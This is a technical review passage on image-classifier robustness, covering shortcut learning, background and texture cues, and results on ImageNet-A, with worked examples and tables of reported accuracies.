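| Four CLIP models | ImageNet | 80.1% | 81.7% | 1.6 |
| ResNet-50 and ALIGN | ImageNet | 76.5% | 83.4% | 6.9 |
| Edge network and BagNet | STL-10 | 56.3% | 61.4% | 5.1 |
| 50 transformers, different random starts | ImageNet-A | 37.9% | 38.8% | 0.9 |
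| 50 transformers, varied settings | ImageNet-A | 37.9% | 42.5% | 4.6 |
| 50 transformers trained to disagree | ImageNet-A | 37.9% | 50.6% | 12.7 |

A more recent approach, *CORE-STACK+* (2026), starts with a varied pool of networks, compares their internal responses and removes networks that are too similar. On ImageNet-C, its standard error score was 4.2 points lower than an ordinary ensemble's 58.7. The biggest improvement, 7.4 points, was on noisy images, where the pool's many convolutional networks tended to fail together.

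Training ensemble members to disagree can't make up for shared features that are too weak. When Rubinstein and colleagues replaced the transformer with a frozen ResNet-18, five ordinary members scored 0.5% on ImageNet-A and five members trained to disagree scored 0.6%. They attribute the low scores to the dataset's filtering, which kept images that ResNets misclassified. The members could combine the ResNet-18's features in different ways, but hardly any of those combinations ranked the right class first.

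## Shortcut learning and the role of backgrounds

Separately trained networks may make the same mistakes because training leads them to the same shortcuts, such as recognising an object by its background. These shortcuts work on test images that resemble the training images, and fail only when the kind of image changes.

Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a small network that learns to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules for telling them apart fit these pictures: shape, number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) and location. The network learned to use location. An ordinary test didn't reveal this because its pictures had the same layout, but accuracy fell to chance once location no longer matched the class.

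Nothing in the training pictures marks shape as the right cue. Which rule a network learns depends on its architecture, its training data, the loss and the training algorithm. A convolutional network, for example, could not have learned the location rule, because it applies the same filters everywhere. Geirhos and colleagues also point to the usual log loss, which does little to push a network to learn more once it has found one simple cue that works. Collecting more photographs often doesn't help, because many of these correlations exist in the world, such as the one between cows and grass.

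### A classifier with two cues

A small made-up example shows why a less reliable cue can win. Suppose a classifier has to tell cows (label +1) from camels (label −1) using two numbers:

- The background cue is +1 for grass and −1 for sand. It agrees with the label in 95% of the training images.
- The shape cue is +0.2 for a cow and −0.2 for a camel. It always agrees with the label, but it is faint.

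The classifier is a logistic regression, which multiplies each cue by a weight and adds the results:

score = w_b × background + w_s × shape

A positive score means "cow". The loss for one image is log(1 + exp(−label × score)). At each training step, gradient descent changes each weight by the learning rate times the average, over all training images, of

label × cue × (1 − p)

where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the right label.

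Both weights start at zero, so p is 50% for every image. For the background cue, label × cue is +1 in 95% of the images and −1 in 5%, which averages 0.9. For the shape cue, the product is always 0.2. The background weight therefore grows 4.5 times as fast as the shape weight, although the background is the less reliable cue. With a learning rate of 1, the background weight is 0.45 and the shape weight is 0.10 after one step. A cow on sand now scores −0.45 + 0.2 × 0.10 = −0.43, so the classifier labels it a camel.

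Here is what happens as training continues:

| Steps | Background weight | Shape weight | Probability of the right label, usual background | Probability of the right label, wrong background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 62% | 39% |
| 10 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 88% | 14% |
| 100 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 95% | 11% |
| About 600 | 1.8 | 9 | 97% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 1.5 | 25 | over 99% | 97% |

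For the first hundred steps, the classifier's mistake on unusual backgrounds gets worse. The classifier soon becomes confident on ordinary images, so 1 − p is small for them and they hardly change the weights. By step 100, the shape weight is growing at less than a fifth of its original rate. An ordinary test would show a steady 95% accuracy throughout this period and would not reveal that the classifier depends almost entirely on the background.

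Longer training eventually fixes the problem because the 5% of images with the wrong background are the only ones with a large loss, and they push the background weight down and the shape weight up. After about 600 steps, the classifier starts to get these images right. The background weight settles near 1.5 rather than returning to zero, while the shape weight keeps growing.

Without those exceptions, the background would agree with the label in every training image, and the shape weight would always be exactly a fifth of the background weight. A cow on sand would then score −0.96 times the background weight, and longer training would only increase the classifier's confidence in the wrong answer.

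Real networks can also deal with exceptions by memorising them. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) studied a similar two-cue problem but added about a thousand random numbers to each example. Logistic regression can use this noise to fit individual exceptions instead of relying more on the dependable cue. It kept a significant weight on the misleading cue until it had thousands of training examples.

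### Training against shortcuts

If the most predictive cue early in training shapes the rule a network learns, making that cue unreliable at the start might reduce shortcut learning. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* by laying an artificial pattern over each CIFAR-10 picture. They varied how often the pattern matched the picture's class, then tested two networks on pictures with a conflicting pattern. The networks averaged 30.5% accuracy when the pattern had matched 10% of the time, which is chance for ten classes, and 8.8% when it had matched 75% of the time.

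The benefit disappeared when the team then trained the networks on pictures whose pattern always matched the class. One pass through these pictures cut the 30.5% to 4.7%, and after 48 passes it was zero. The two-cue example predicts this result for training data without exceptions. CLIP's loss of accuracy on ImageNet-A after further training on ImageNet may be a milder case of the same effect, but Park and colleagues tested only artificial cues, not natural hard photographs.

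Li and colleagues changed the training objective instead. An ordinary classifier learns the probability of a label given an image. A generative classifier learns how probable an image is given each label, and then applies Bayes' rule:

p(label | image) is proportional to p(image | label) × p(label)

A diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images, can be used as a generative classifier. It adds random noise to a picture, predicts that noise once for each possible label, and chooses the label with the smallest error. Because the model has to account for the whole picture, it can't reduce its loss to almost nothing by relying on one convenient cue. In a test on text, the gradients from typical training examples soon vanished for an ordinary classifier but not for a generative one.

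One of their five tests was Waterbirds, a set of composite pictures in which waterbirds mostly appear on water and landbirds on land. The usual score is worst-group accuracy, which is a classifier's accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handles worst. Ordinary training reached 32.2% and the generative classifier 79.4%. The generative classifier also did best on the other four tests, which used celebrity faces, tissue scans, satellite images and online comments, though its lead was sometimes small. On the faces it scored 69.4%, compared with 68.9% for an ordinary classifier with rebalanced training data.

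Generative classifiers are not always better, however. When Li and colleagues made the dependable cue in their two-cue problem noisier, the generative method became worse than logistic regression. The diffusion version is also very slow because it processes each picture several times for every class.

None of those five tests uses natural adversarial examples. In an earlier paper from 2023, Alexander Li, Deepak Pathak and others tested a diffusion classifier on ImageNet-A and reported some effective robustness without extra training data. That result is encouraging but hard to interpret, because effective robustness is an unstable measure on ImageNet-A. The diffusion model could also have an advantage because it differs greatly from the ResNet-50s used to filter the photographs.

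### Failures seen in ImageNet-A

Hendrycks and colleagues noticed several apparent shortcuts while looking through tens of thousands of candidate photographs. Networks labelled wood as nails, hummingbird feeders as hummingbirds and snow as shovels. They also associated leafy branches with capuchin monkeys, and dumpsters with garbage trucks. The two things in each pair often appear together, so one could have become a cue for the other.

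Other mistakes involved the object more than its surroundings. Networks confused tricycles with bicycles, and digital clocks with keyboards and calculators. For a swimming alligator, the predicted class jumped between unrelated ones from one frame to the next, including "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel". The classifier seems to have had no strong evidence for any class, so small changes in the picture changed its answer. A fixed association with water can't easily explain these jumps, since the water is presumably there in every frame.

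These are the researchers' observations, supported by heatmaps for some photographs, not controlled tests. The researchers looked only at mistakes, so they couldn't tell how often a network correctly labels a photograph containing wood as something other than "nail". To show that the wood caused the error, someone would have to change only the wood and see whether the network's answer changed.

*Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* examined heatmaps more systematically, using 100 random ImageNet-A photographs and Grad-CAM, a method that marks the regions that contributed most to a class's score. ResNeXt-50 classified 6% of the photographs correctly. In about 70% of its mistakes, the marked region didn't overlap with the object. For example, the heatmap marked the surroundings of a stingray that the network classified as a volcano with 88% confidence, and the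 wooden bridge under a lynx that it labelled "park bench".

Heatmaps have a weakness, though, because a cue's influence can move around inside the network. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, measured this by running a classifier on two versions of a picture, one with a cue such as a background and one without it. At a chosen layer, they took the values at the cue's location in the version with the cue and replaced them with the values from the version without it. They then let the network finish and computed

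withdrawability = (score with cue − score after replacement) / (score with cue − score without cue)

where the score is that of the class the network originally predicted. A value of 1 means that the replacement removed the cue's whole effect, and 0 means that it removed none.

The replacement removed most of the effect in early layers, but from about 60% of the way through the network it usually stopped working, because the cue had already affected the values at other locations. This held for ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. Grad-CAM normally uses a late layer, where a region marked on the object may already contain information from the background. The 70% figure is therefore suggestive, but it doesn't measure how many mistakes the background caused.

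Wang and Lu also trained an add-on that replaces the values before this point. On Waterbirds, it raised accuracy on the worst group from 75.8% to 93.8%. The ordinary classifier did much better here than in Li and colleagues' test, at least partly because it had first been trained on ImageNet. The add-on requires the location of the misleading cue, which nobody knows in advance for a new photograph. The main tests also used composite pictures rather than naturally hard ones.

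### Putting objects on different backgrounds

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) directly tested the background's effect by cutting objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasting them onto other backgrounds. They grouped the photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, vehicle and insect. One test set put each object on a background from another photograph of its class, and another used backgrounds from random classes. Both sets contain the same cutting and pasting flaws, so the difference in accuracy measures the effect of the background's class.

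A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scored 82.3% on images with backgrounds from the correct class and 76.3% on images with random backgrounds, a gap of 6 points. The gap ranged from 6 to 14 points across five ImageNet networks, and from about 13 to 22 points across networks trained only on the nine broad classes. Having fewer training images or coarser classes explained little of the difference between the two groups, and the team did not identify its cause.

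Backgrounds alone also carry a lot of information. Networks trained on pictures with the object removed classified 40–50% of the original photographs correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. A network trained normally on the nine classes needed the background to classify about 35% of the test photographs correctly.

A gap of 6 to 14 points is far smaller than the 88-point drop on ImageNet-A, but random backgrounds are a mild test. When the team searched for the most harmful background for each object, 87.5% of the objects had at least one that made the network predict the background's class. A single background from an insect picture could make the network label up to 52% of the other objects as insects. ImageNet-A was also built by searching for failures, so this harsher test is the closer comparison. It shows that backgrounds can cause failures on that scale in composite pictures, but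 not that they did so in ImageNet-A.

Training on images with randomly swapped backgrounds raised accuracy on such images by 17.3 points but lowered it somewhat on the original photographs. More accurate ImageNet networks were better at classifying backgrounds alone, but were also less affected by mismatched ones. A network can therefore extract more information from the background and still rely on it less when it doesn't match the object.

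The effect persists in newer models. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) tested 35 models, including CLIP, on objects pasted into scenes related to them to varying degrees. They measured how related two ImageNet classes are by comparing the last-layer weights for each class in ten trained networks. Accuracy was 9 to 19 points lower for the least related pairs of object and scene than for the most related.

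Distances based on the meanings of the class names gave differently shaped curves, so the steady decline in accuracy seems to depend on how classes look and not on whether the combination of object and scene makes sense. For some scenes, mostly ones with man-made surroundings, accuracy instead rose as the object became less related.

Bersch and colleagues also examined a vision transformer and found mistakes where many individual patches indicated the right class but the final answer was wrong. In 98.7% of these cases, the right class was among the network's top five. A simple rule that sometimes switched to the second-ranked class raised accuracy by 5.7 points, although the team chose the rule using the same pictures. Most of the decline, however, came from pictures in which hardly any patches indicated the object, and these became more common as the scene became less related to it. All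 of these pictures are composites, so they show how backgrounds affect classifiers in general but not how much backgrounds contribute to the failures in ImageNet-A.

### Cropping ImageNet-A's photographs

*Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* measured how much the background affects the classification of natural adversarial examples by removing much of it from the photographs in ImageNet-A. It first used an object detector, a program that draws boxes around objects and labels each one, trained on ImageNet photographs that come with boxes. The label of the detector's most confident box counted as its answer. Ten volunteers then cropped the ImageNet-A photographs by hand and discarded some that had several labelled objects or nothing recognisable, which left 7,373.

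The team also built a new test set, ImageNet-A-Plus, from the cropped photographs. They dropped those with extremely small objects and those that a ResNet-50 could now classify. They cropped the rest so that the object fills about the usual share of the picture for its class in ImageNet, for example 68% for a red fox and 12% for a volleyball. The last two columns of the table compare accuracy on the remaining 3,286 photographs before and after this cropping.

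| Network | ImageNet-A | With object detector | Cropped by hand | Plus images, before | Plus images, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0% | 10.2% | 25.2% | 0% | 0% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 5.9% | 22.3% | 34.8% | 5.2% | 13.4% |
| ResNeXt-101 with Squeeze-and-Excitation | 14.2% | 22.2% | 38.0% | 9.6% | 19.7% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 38.1% | 45.7% | 49.3% | 28.6% | 36.3% |
| EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp | 44.7% | 54.0% | 59.6% | 35.5% | 49.6% |

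AdvProp is a training method that adds pixel-attacked images as extra examples. ResNet-50 scores zero on ImageNet-A-Plus because the team used it to filter the images a second time. This second filtering also removed many photographs that cropping had fixed, so the gains in the last two columns understate how much cropping helps on ImageNet-A as a whole.

Hand cropping improved every network's accuracy. Assuming these networks would get about 90% on ordinary photographs of the same classes, cropping recovered between a fifth and a third of the accuracy they had lost.

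Some of that gain comes from the object's larger size, because a cropped object is enlarged to fill the network's input. The team tried to separate this effect from that of removing the background by feeding ResNet-50 the crops at roughly the objects' original size. It scored 16.9% on these, compared with 25.2% on the enlarged crops. About two thirds of the improvement therefore came from removing the background. The true share may be higher, since a network trained on 224-pixel images usually does worse on much smaller ones.

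The most informative cases are the 2,140 photographs in which the object's longer side took up more than half the frame before cropping. ResNet-50 classified only 11.9% of these correctly after cropping. A large or cluttered background can't be the main reason it got the other 88% wrong, because cropping left so little background.

Cropping can also remove useful context, so accuracy on cropped images doesn't show exactly what a network would score if the background stopped misleading it. In Bersch and colleagues' tests, accuracy was 12 to 16 points lower for objects on plain backgrounds than for the original photographs. Taesiri and colleagues found that zooming in on the centre raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-A from 0.09% to 14.58%. Zooming helped every ImageNet-trained network in their study but not CLIP, which they suggest needs some background to recognise an object.

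They also measured how often at least one of many zoomed and shifted crops gave the right answer. With 324 crops per photograph, ResNet-50 reached 66.7% and CLIP 98.5%. These are upper limits rather than achievable accuracies, because picking the right crop requires knowing the answer. With 324 attempts and 200 classes, even guessing could hit every answer. The more useful result is that ResNet-50 failed on a third of ImageNet-A in all of the crops.

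People can still recognise most of the cropped photographs. In the human test on ImageNet-A-Plus described earlier, at least one of the two annotators was right on 553 of the 600 photographs, or 92%. The best network in the table got about half of the full set right.

The mistakes that remain after cropping seem to come from the object's appearance. ResNet-50 classified a chameleon as a lynx and a red fox as a flamingo, which the team attributes to the animals' unusual shapes. It classified a monarch butterfly behind gauze as an apron, perhaps because it relied on the texture of the cloth.

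## Texture and shape

A network that labels a butterfly behind gauze as an apron may be recognising objects by their texture instead of their shape. Researchers have found strong signs of this in tests with artificial images, but they disagree about what those tests measure. Even if networks do rely on texture, that may not explain their failures on ImageNet-A.

### The cue-conflict experiment

The cat with elephant skin is one of 1,280 pictures that Geirhos and Michaelis made to put shape and texture in conflict. They started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 photographs of textures, such as animal fur or a mass of bottles. They combined objects with textures by style transfer, which repeatedly adjusts the pixels of a new picture so that the layout of a trained network's responses to it resembles the layout for the object, while the overall statistics of the responses,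 ignoring position, resemble those for the texture.

The objects and textures come from 16 classes: five animals (cat, dog, bear, elephant and bird), five vehicles (car, truck, bicycle, airplane and boat) and six household objects (chair, oven, knife, bottle, keyboard and clock). There are five pictures for every pairing of a shape class with a texture class. The two classes match in 80 pictures and conflict in the other 1,200. The team used only objects and textures that all four test networks had classified correctly, so a network that fails to identify the cat in a combined picture can still recognise the same cat in the original photograph.

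Ten people saw each picture for a fifth of a second, followed by a flash of visual noise to limit further processing. They then had a second and a half to click on one of 16 icons. The instructions told them that there was no right or wrong answer. For the networks, the team grouped ImageNet's 1,000 classes into the same 16, so "tabby cat" counted as "cat". The score is

shape bias = shape decisions / (shape decisions + texture decisions)

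where a shape decision is an answer that matches the class of the shape, and a texture decision is one that matches the class of the texture.

| | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

The shape bias formula leaves out the many answers that match neither class. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, give separate figures for their own ResNet-50. It chose the shape's class for 11.7% of the pictures and the texture's class for 48.4%, so its shape bias was 11.7 / (11.7 + 48.4) = 19.5%. It chose something else for the remaining 40%. Two networks can therefore have the same shape bias even if one recognises far more of the pictures.

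Geirhos and Michaelis also tested the networks on pictures without a conflict between texture and shape. The networks did much worse than people on black silhouettes, and worse still on drawings of edges. That fits a reliance on texture, but the training images included no silhouettes or line drawings, so unfamiliarity could also explain it. They designed the conflict pictures to look more like photographs to avoid this problem.

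### Classifying from small patches

If texture is enough to classify ImageNet's photographs, training on them does little to make a network learn shape. Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge tested whether texture is enough with BagNets, modified ResNet-50s in which each response depends only on a small square of the photograph. A BagNet pools the evidence from all the squares without using their arrangement, so it can detect an ear and a paw but not whether they are in the right places.

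Geirhos and Michaelis tested BagNets on ordinary photographs and on Stylized-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet in which they repainted every photograph in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. The repainted images mostly keep their outlines, but their surface texture no longer indicates the class. The table shows how often the right class was among a network's top five guesses, with each network trained and tested on the same kind of image.

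| Network | Size of patch | Ordinary photographs | Repainted photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 9 × 9 pixels | 70.0% | 10.0% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 × 17 pixels | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 × 33 pixels | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| ResNet-50 | Whole image | 92.9% | 79.0% |

A network restricted to squares of 33 by 33 pixels, each about 2% of a standard input image, comes within seven percentage points of ResNet-50's accuracy on ordinary photographs but falls 30 points behind on repainted ones. Local detail is therefore enough to classify ImageNet photographs fairly well, though this doesn't prove that an unrestricted ResNet-50 relies on it. Local detail also includes small shapes as well as texture, since a 33-pixel square can contain an eye or part of a wheel.

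### Where the preference comes from

Convolutional networks can learn to use shape. When Geirhos and Michaelis trained a ResNet-50 only on the repainted photographs, its shape bias rose from 22% to 81%, but its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet fell from 76.1% to 60.2%. Training on both kinds of image and then again on ordinary ones brought accuracy up to 76.7%, slightly above the standard network's.

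Hermann and colleagues tested whether shape is harder than texture for these networks to learn. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on images whose shape and texture conflicted, using either the shape or the texture as the label. One set consisted of Navon figures, large letters built from small copies of a different letter. The shape and the texture in these figures are both letters and differ only in size, so neither task is harder in principle. Both networks learned to identify the large letter at least as accurately as the small one. The preference for texture therefore seems to come from training on ImageNet.

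One cause of the reliance on texture is random cropping during training. The standard method takes a random piece covering 8% to 100% of each photograph and enlarges it. A small piece of a dog photograph may show only fur, but the network is still trained to label it "dog". When Hermann and colleagues cropped the centre of each photograph instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, but its accuracy fell from 76.6% to 70.7%.

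They then distorted the photographs to make surface details less reliable. Each row of this table includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with random crops | 19.5% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| Colour distortion | 25.8% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
| Blur | 30.7% | 76.8% | 29.0% |
| Noise | 36.1% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
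| Crops of at least 64% of the photograph | 48.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| Distortions applied more often | 55.2% | 72.0% | 30.4% |
| Training three times as long | 62.2% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

The final network bases most of its decisions on shape, although it was never trained on repainted photographs. Most of its gain in accuracy on sketches came from the first change, colour distortion. After that, shape bias rose by another 36 points, but accuracy on sketches rose by only two or three. Even on sketches, which consist of little besides shape, a higher shape bias didn't reliably bring higher accuracy.

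Other parts of the design mattered less. SimCLR, a method that learns without labels by matching distorted copies of the same photograph, gave a shape bias of 37.0%. A network trained with labels on the same distortions reached 40.4%, so the distortions probably explain SimCLR's score. Replacing all of ResNet-50's convolutions with local attention lowered the shape bias only slightly, from 23.2% to 20.2%.

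A network can also have a low shape bias and still retain information about shape. Hermann and colleagues froze a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and fitted a simple classifier to the values in one of its last layers. This classifier identified the shape in 66.2% of the conflict pictures and the texture in 80.9%, where guessing would get 6.25%. Accuracy on shape fell after the next step, in which the network averages each filter's responses over the whole image. Much of the information about shape therefore reaches the network's last layers but has little influence on its answer.

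### Three objections to the conflict pictures

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the experiment doesn't isolate texture. Style transfer copies colours and pieces of outline along with the surface pattern. In one picture of a boat with the "texture" of chairs, the pattern contains recognisable bits of chair. Geirhos and Michaelis deliberately defined texture broadly, so that many bottles side by side count as a texture. A network that classifies such a pattern as a bottle may have recognised the shape of a small bottle.

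Burgert and colleagues also object that the texture fills the background. In a picture of an airplane made from clocks, the clocks cover the background, which was plain white in the original photograph and supported no class. The airplane's outline takes up only part of the frame. Convolutional networks add up evidence from every position, so they collect more for the texture's class than for the shape's.

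The third objection is that the human participants answered by clicking on icons that were silhouettes of the objects. Somebody unsure whether to answer "cat" or "elephant" may have looked for the icon that matched the outline on the screen.

The icons can't have affected the networks' scores, and they would have had to influence people very strongly to create the whole gap between 22% and 96%. The other two problems are in the pictures, which people and networks both saw, yet people still mostly chose the shape. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that people and these networks use different information, but weaker evidence that the networks prefer texture in the strict sense. They could be favouring small details of any kind over the arrangement of the whole object. BagNets' success and Burgert and colleagues' own experiments, which remove one cue at a time, fit this reading just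 as well.

Another, more basic problem is that a conflict between shape and texture shows which cue a network follows, but not how much the network needs it. For example, a network that could classify 90% of photographs from shape alone and 95% from texture alone might follow texture in nearly every conflict, yet lose little accuracy if the texture disappeared.

### Looking for the wrong texture in ImageNet-A

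Some of the mistakes Hendrycks and colleagues noticed in ImageNet-A look like texture errors, such as networks confusing metal with sundials. But networks also confused thin radiating lines with harvestmen (long-legged relatives of spiders), and such lines are closer to a local shape than to a texture.

Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024), in *Err on the Side of Texture*, make a much stronger claim, that texture bias explains why natural adversarial examples exist. They start with 362,880 synthetic pictures of 56 kinds of texture, such as "hairy", "waffled" and "grid", and run them all through a classifier trained on ImageNet. From the answers they calculate a Texture Association Value for every pairing of a texture i with an object class j:

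TAV_ij = PT_ij × (1 − TH_i) × PO_ij × (1 − OH_j)

- PT_ij is the share of pictures of texture i that the classifier labels as class j.
- PO_ij is the share of all the "class j" answers that come from pictures of texture i.
- TH_i is the entropy of texture i's answers, −(PT_i1 log PT_i1 + PT_i2 log PT_i2 + …). It is zero if they all name one class and grows as they spread over more classes.
- OH_j is the entropy of the textures behind the "class j" answers, calculated in the same way from the PO values.

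The value is high only if a texture leads mostly to one class and that class comes mostly from one texture. For example, take just two textures, striped and waffled, with 100 pictures each, and two classes, zebra and waffle iron. Suppose the classifier labels 90 striped pictures "zebra" and 10 "waffle iron", and does the reverse for the waffled ones. For striped and zebra, PT and PO are both 0.9. With logarithms to base 2, both entropies are 0.47, so the value is 0.9 × 0.53 × 0.9 × 0.53 = 0.23. For striped and waffle iron it is only 0.003. (With more classes, the entropies have to be rescaled to stay between 0 and 1, or the terms in brackets could become negative.)

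These tests are evidence that texture alone can be enough for a classifier to assign a label. ResNet-50 gave object labels with over 96% confidence to more than 25,000 of the texture pictures, although they contained no object. Many of the associations make sense, such as waffled patterns with waffle irons and grids with window screens. The association between paisley and aprons is less helpful, since an apron can have any pattern.

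To identify the texture in a real photograph, Hoak and colleagues then compare the classifier's probabilities for the photograph with each texture's row of association values. They measure the match by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers have the same proportions. They assign the photograph the texture that matches best. An object class's dominant texture is the one this method finds most often in the class's ordinary ImageNet photographs.

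By this measure, more than 90% of ImageNet-A's photographs lack the dominant texture of their true class. Up to 60% have the dominant texture of the class that the network wrongly predicted.

### Why the 90% figure is circular

The method never examines the photograph's surface directly. It sees only the classifier's output, and that output already contains the mistake. A made-up example with three classes and three textures shows the consequence. These are the association values:

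| Texture | Lynx | Waffle iron | Window screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hairy | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Waffled | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Grid | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Two classifiers can have the same association values even if only one of them correctly classifies a given photograph of a lynx.

| | Lynx | Waffle iron | Window screen | Match with hairy | Match with waffled | Match with grid | Texture "found" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
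| First classifier | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.19 | Hairy |
| Second classifier | 10% | 20% | 70% | 0.14 | 0.45 | 0.99 | Grid |

The method reports fur for one classifier and a grid for the other on the same photograph. The second classifier may have misclassified it because of the background, an odd pose or the animal's small size, but the method would report a grid in all three cases.

In Hoak and colleagues' test, ResNet-50 classifies 0.00% of ImageNet-A correctly, so all its predictions are wrong. The 1,000 classes share 56 textures. If the dominant textures were spread evenly, a randomly chosen class would have the same texture as the true class only about one time in 56. This method should therefore find textures that disagree with the true class at roughly the reported rate of over 90% in any set of misclassified photographs, whatever caused the errors.

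The same circularity affects the paper's results on ordinary photographs. Models were up to 67 percentage points more accurate on photographs with the dominant texture for their class than on the rest. But a photograph that the classifier gets wrong tends to receive another class's texture, which puts it among the rest. The finding that ImageNet-A's photographs are "more textured" than ordinary ones has the same weakness because it comes from the same similarity scores.

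Hoak and colleagues compared their method with human judgement. Ten graduate students each looked at 200 photographs and chose the best description of each from four textures, the method's answer and three random ones. They agreed with the method 61% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Agreement was above 90% for "hairy" and "fluffy" but only 13% for "cobwebbed".

However, these photographs came from the ordinary ImageNet validation set, most of which ResNet-50 classifies correctly. When the network correctly recognises a bear, the texture label "hairy" is probably right even if the method that produced it didn't analyse the fur. The check therefore provides little evidence about misclassified photographs. It would be more informative to ask people to name the textures in ImageNet-A photographs without showing them the network's answers, and measure how often they name the texture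 of the predicted class.

The texture explanation may still be right for many of the photographs. Hoak and colleagues show several that ResNet-50 mistook for honeycombs, and their surfaces do look alike. But neither a few chosen examples nor the 90% figure can establish how common such errors are.

### Does training on shape help?

If texture caused most of the failures, a network that relies on it less should do better. Style-transfer training is a good way to test this because it greatly increases shape bias. Hendrycks and colleagues found that it raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-A only from 2.17% to 2.30%, or about ten more photographs out of 7,500.

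Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, compared many more training methods. They tested 48 ResNet-50 networks trained without photographs from outside ImageNet. Only networks with a strong texture bias improved markedly on ImageNet-A. The table gives a selection.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | ImageNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 21% | 76.2% | 0.03% |
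| Ordinary training by another team | 21% | 75.8% | 1.9% |
| Repainted photographs only | 81% | 60.2% | 2.4% |
| Hardened against strong pixel attacks | 72% | 54.5% | 2.1% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 52% | 75.8% | 3.9% |
| Conflicting images, labelled by shape | 28% | 76.2% | 3.0% |
| Conflicting images, labelled by texture | 20% | 75.3% | 2.3% |
| Conflicting images, with both labels | 26% | 76.9% | 3.4% |
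| Newer recipe with the lowest shape bias (timm A3) | 13% | 77.6% | 6.4% |
| Newer recipe with the best ImageNet-A score (torchvision V2) | 17% | 80.3% | 16.7% |

The original network's 0.03% accuracy is a poor baseline because that network, or a close copy, was probably used to filter images for ImageNet-A. A fresh network with ordinary training reaches 1.9%, and one trained on repainted photographs alone does half a percentage point better.

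Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that the misleading cues in ImageNet-A may have more to do with shape, and that a network needs some texture bias to overcome them. The comparison doesn't establish this, because the networks differ in much more than their shape bias. For example, the newer recipes train for longer and blend photographs with Mixup and CutMix, both of which raised accuracy on ImageNet-A in Hendrycks and colleagues' tests. CutMix also cuts up outlines, so it might lower shape bias too. Higher accuracy and lower shape bias would then occur together even if neither caused the other.

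Taori and colleagues found that accuracy on ImageNet-A climbs steeply once a network's accuracy on ordinary photographs exceeds that of the original ResNet-50. Among the 48 networks, those with more shape bias were less accurate on ordinary photographs. The network trained on repainted photographs was only 60.2% accurate on ordinary ones, so one would expect it to fail on ImageNet-A regardless of the cues it used.

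It is fairer to compare networks with the same accuracy on ImageNet. One of the 48 networks learned from photographs altered by AugMix and by DeepAugment, which distorts them by passing them through a randomly modified network. Its accuracy on ImageNet is 75.8%, the same as that of the fresh network with ordinary training, but its shape bias is 52% instead of 21%, and its accuracy on ImageNet-A is 3.9% instead of 1.9%. Similarly, of the three networks trained on conflicting images, the two that learned from shape labels did slightly better than the one that learned only from texture labels. Using shape more may therefore help a little, though these training methods could also have helped in other ways.

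The correlation between accuracy and shape bias can be positive or negative, depending on which networks a study includes. Hermann and colleagues compared 16 architectures with the same training settings and found that the more accurate ones had a higher shape bias. Gavrikov and Keuper kept the architecture fixed, varied the training and found the opposite.

A high shape bias doesn't guarantee a good score on ImageNet-A, since the network with a shape bias of 81% gets almost everything wrong. A network can also do better than the others without a high shape bias, as the best of the 48 compared has only 17%. Shape bias is measured on artificial pictures, so it may not reflect how much a network uses shape to classify real photographs.

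All 48 networks are small by current standards and were trained only on ImageNet. In Burgert and colleagues' tests, models trained on images paired with text relied on cues most similarly to people. Such models also do far better on ImageNet-A, but they differ from ResNet-50 in their data, size and training, so their better scores can't be attributed to shape alone. More data doesn't always change the preference for texture. Gavrikov and Keuper also measured a ResNet-50 trained with 100 million additional photographs, which did better than the original on most tests but still had a shape bias of 21%.

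### Penalising texture during training

A more recent method tries to remove texture from the network's internal features instead of from the training photographs. Anilkumar Girija, Hoemann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning*, from the German Aerospace Center, either leave each training photograph unchanged or apply blur, speckle noise or a change of colour. A small additional network, the texture head, looks at the main network's features and tries to tell which of the four treatments the photograph received. Training normally moves each weight in the direction that reduces the loss. For the texture head's loss L, the main network's weights move the other way:

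new weight = old weight + α × λ × (slope of L with respect to that weight)

Here α is the learning rate and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The plus sign, which would be a minus in ordinary training, makes the main network learn features from which the texture head can't recognise the treatment. Discarding the fine detail needed to spot blur or noise is meant to make the network rely less on textures such as fur and scales too.

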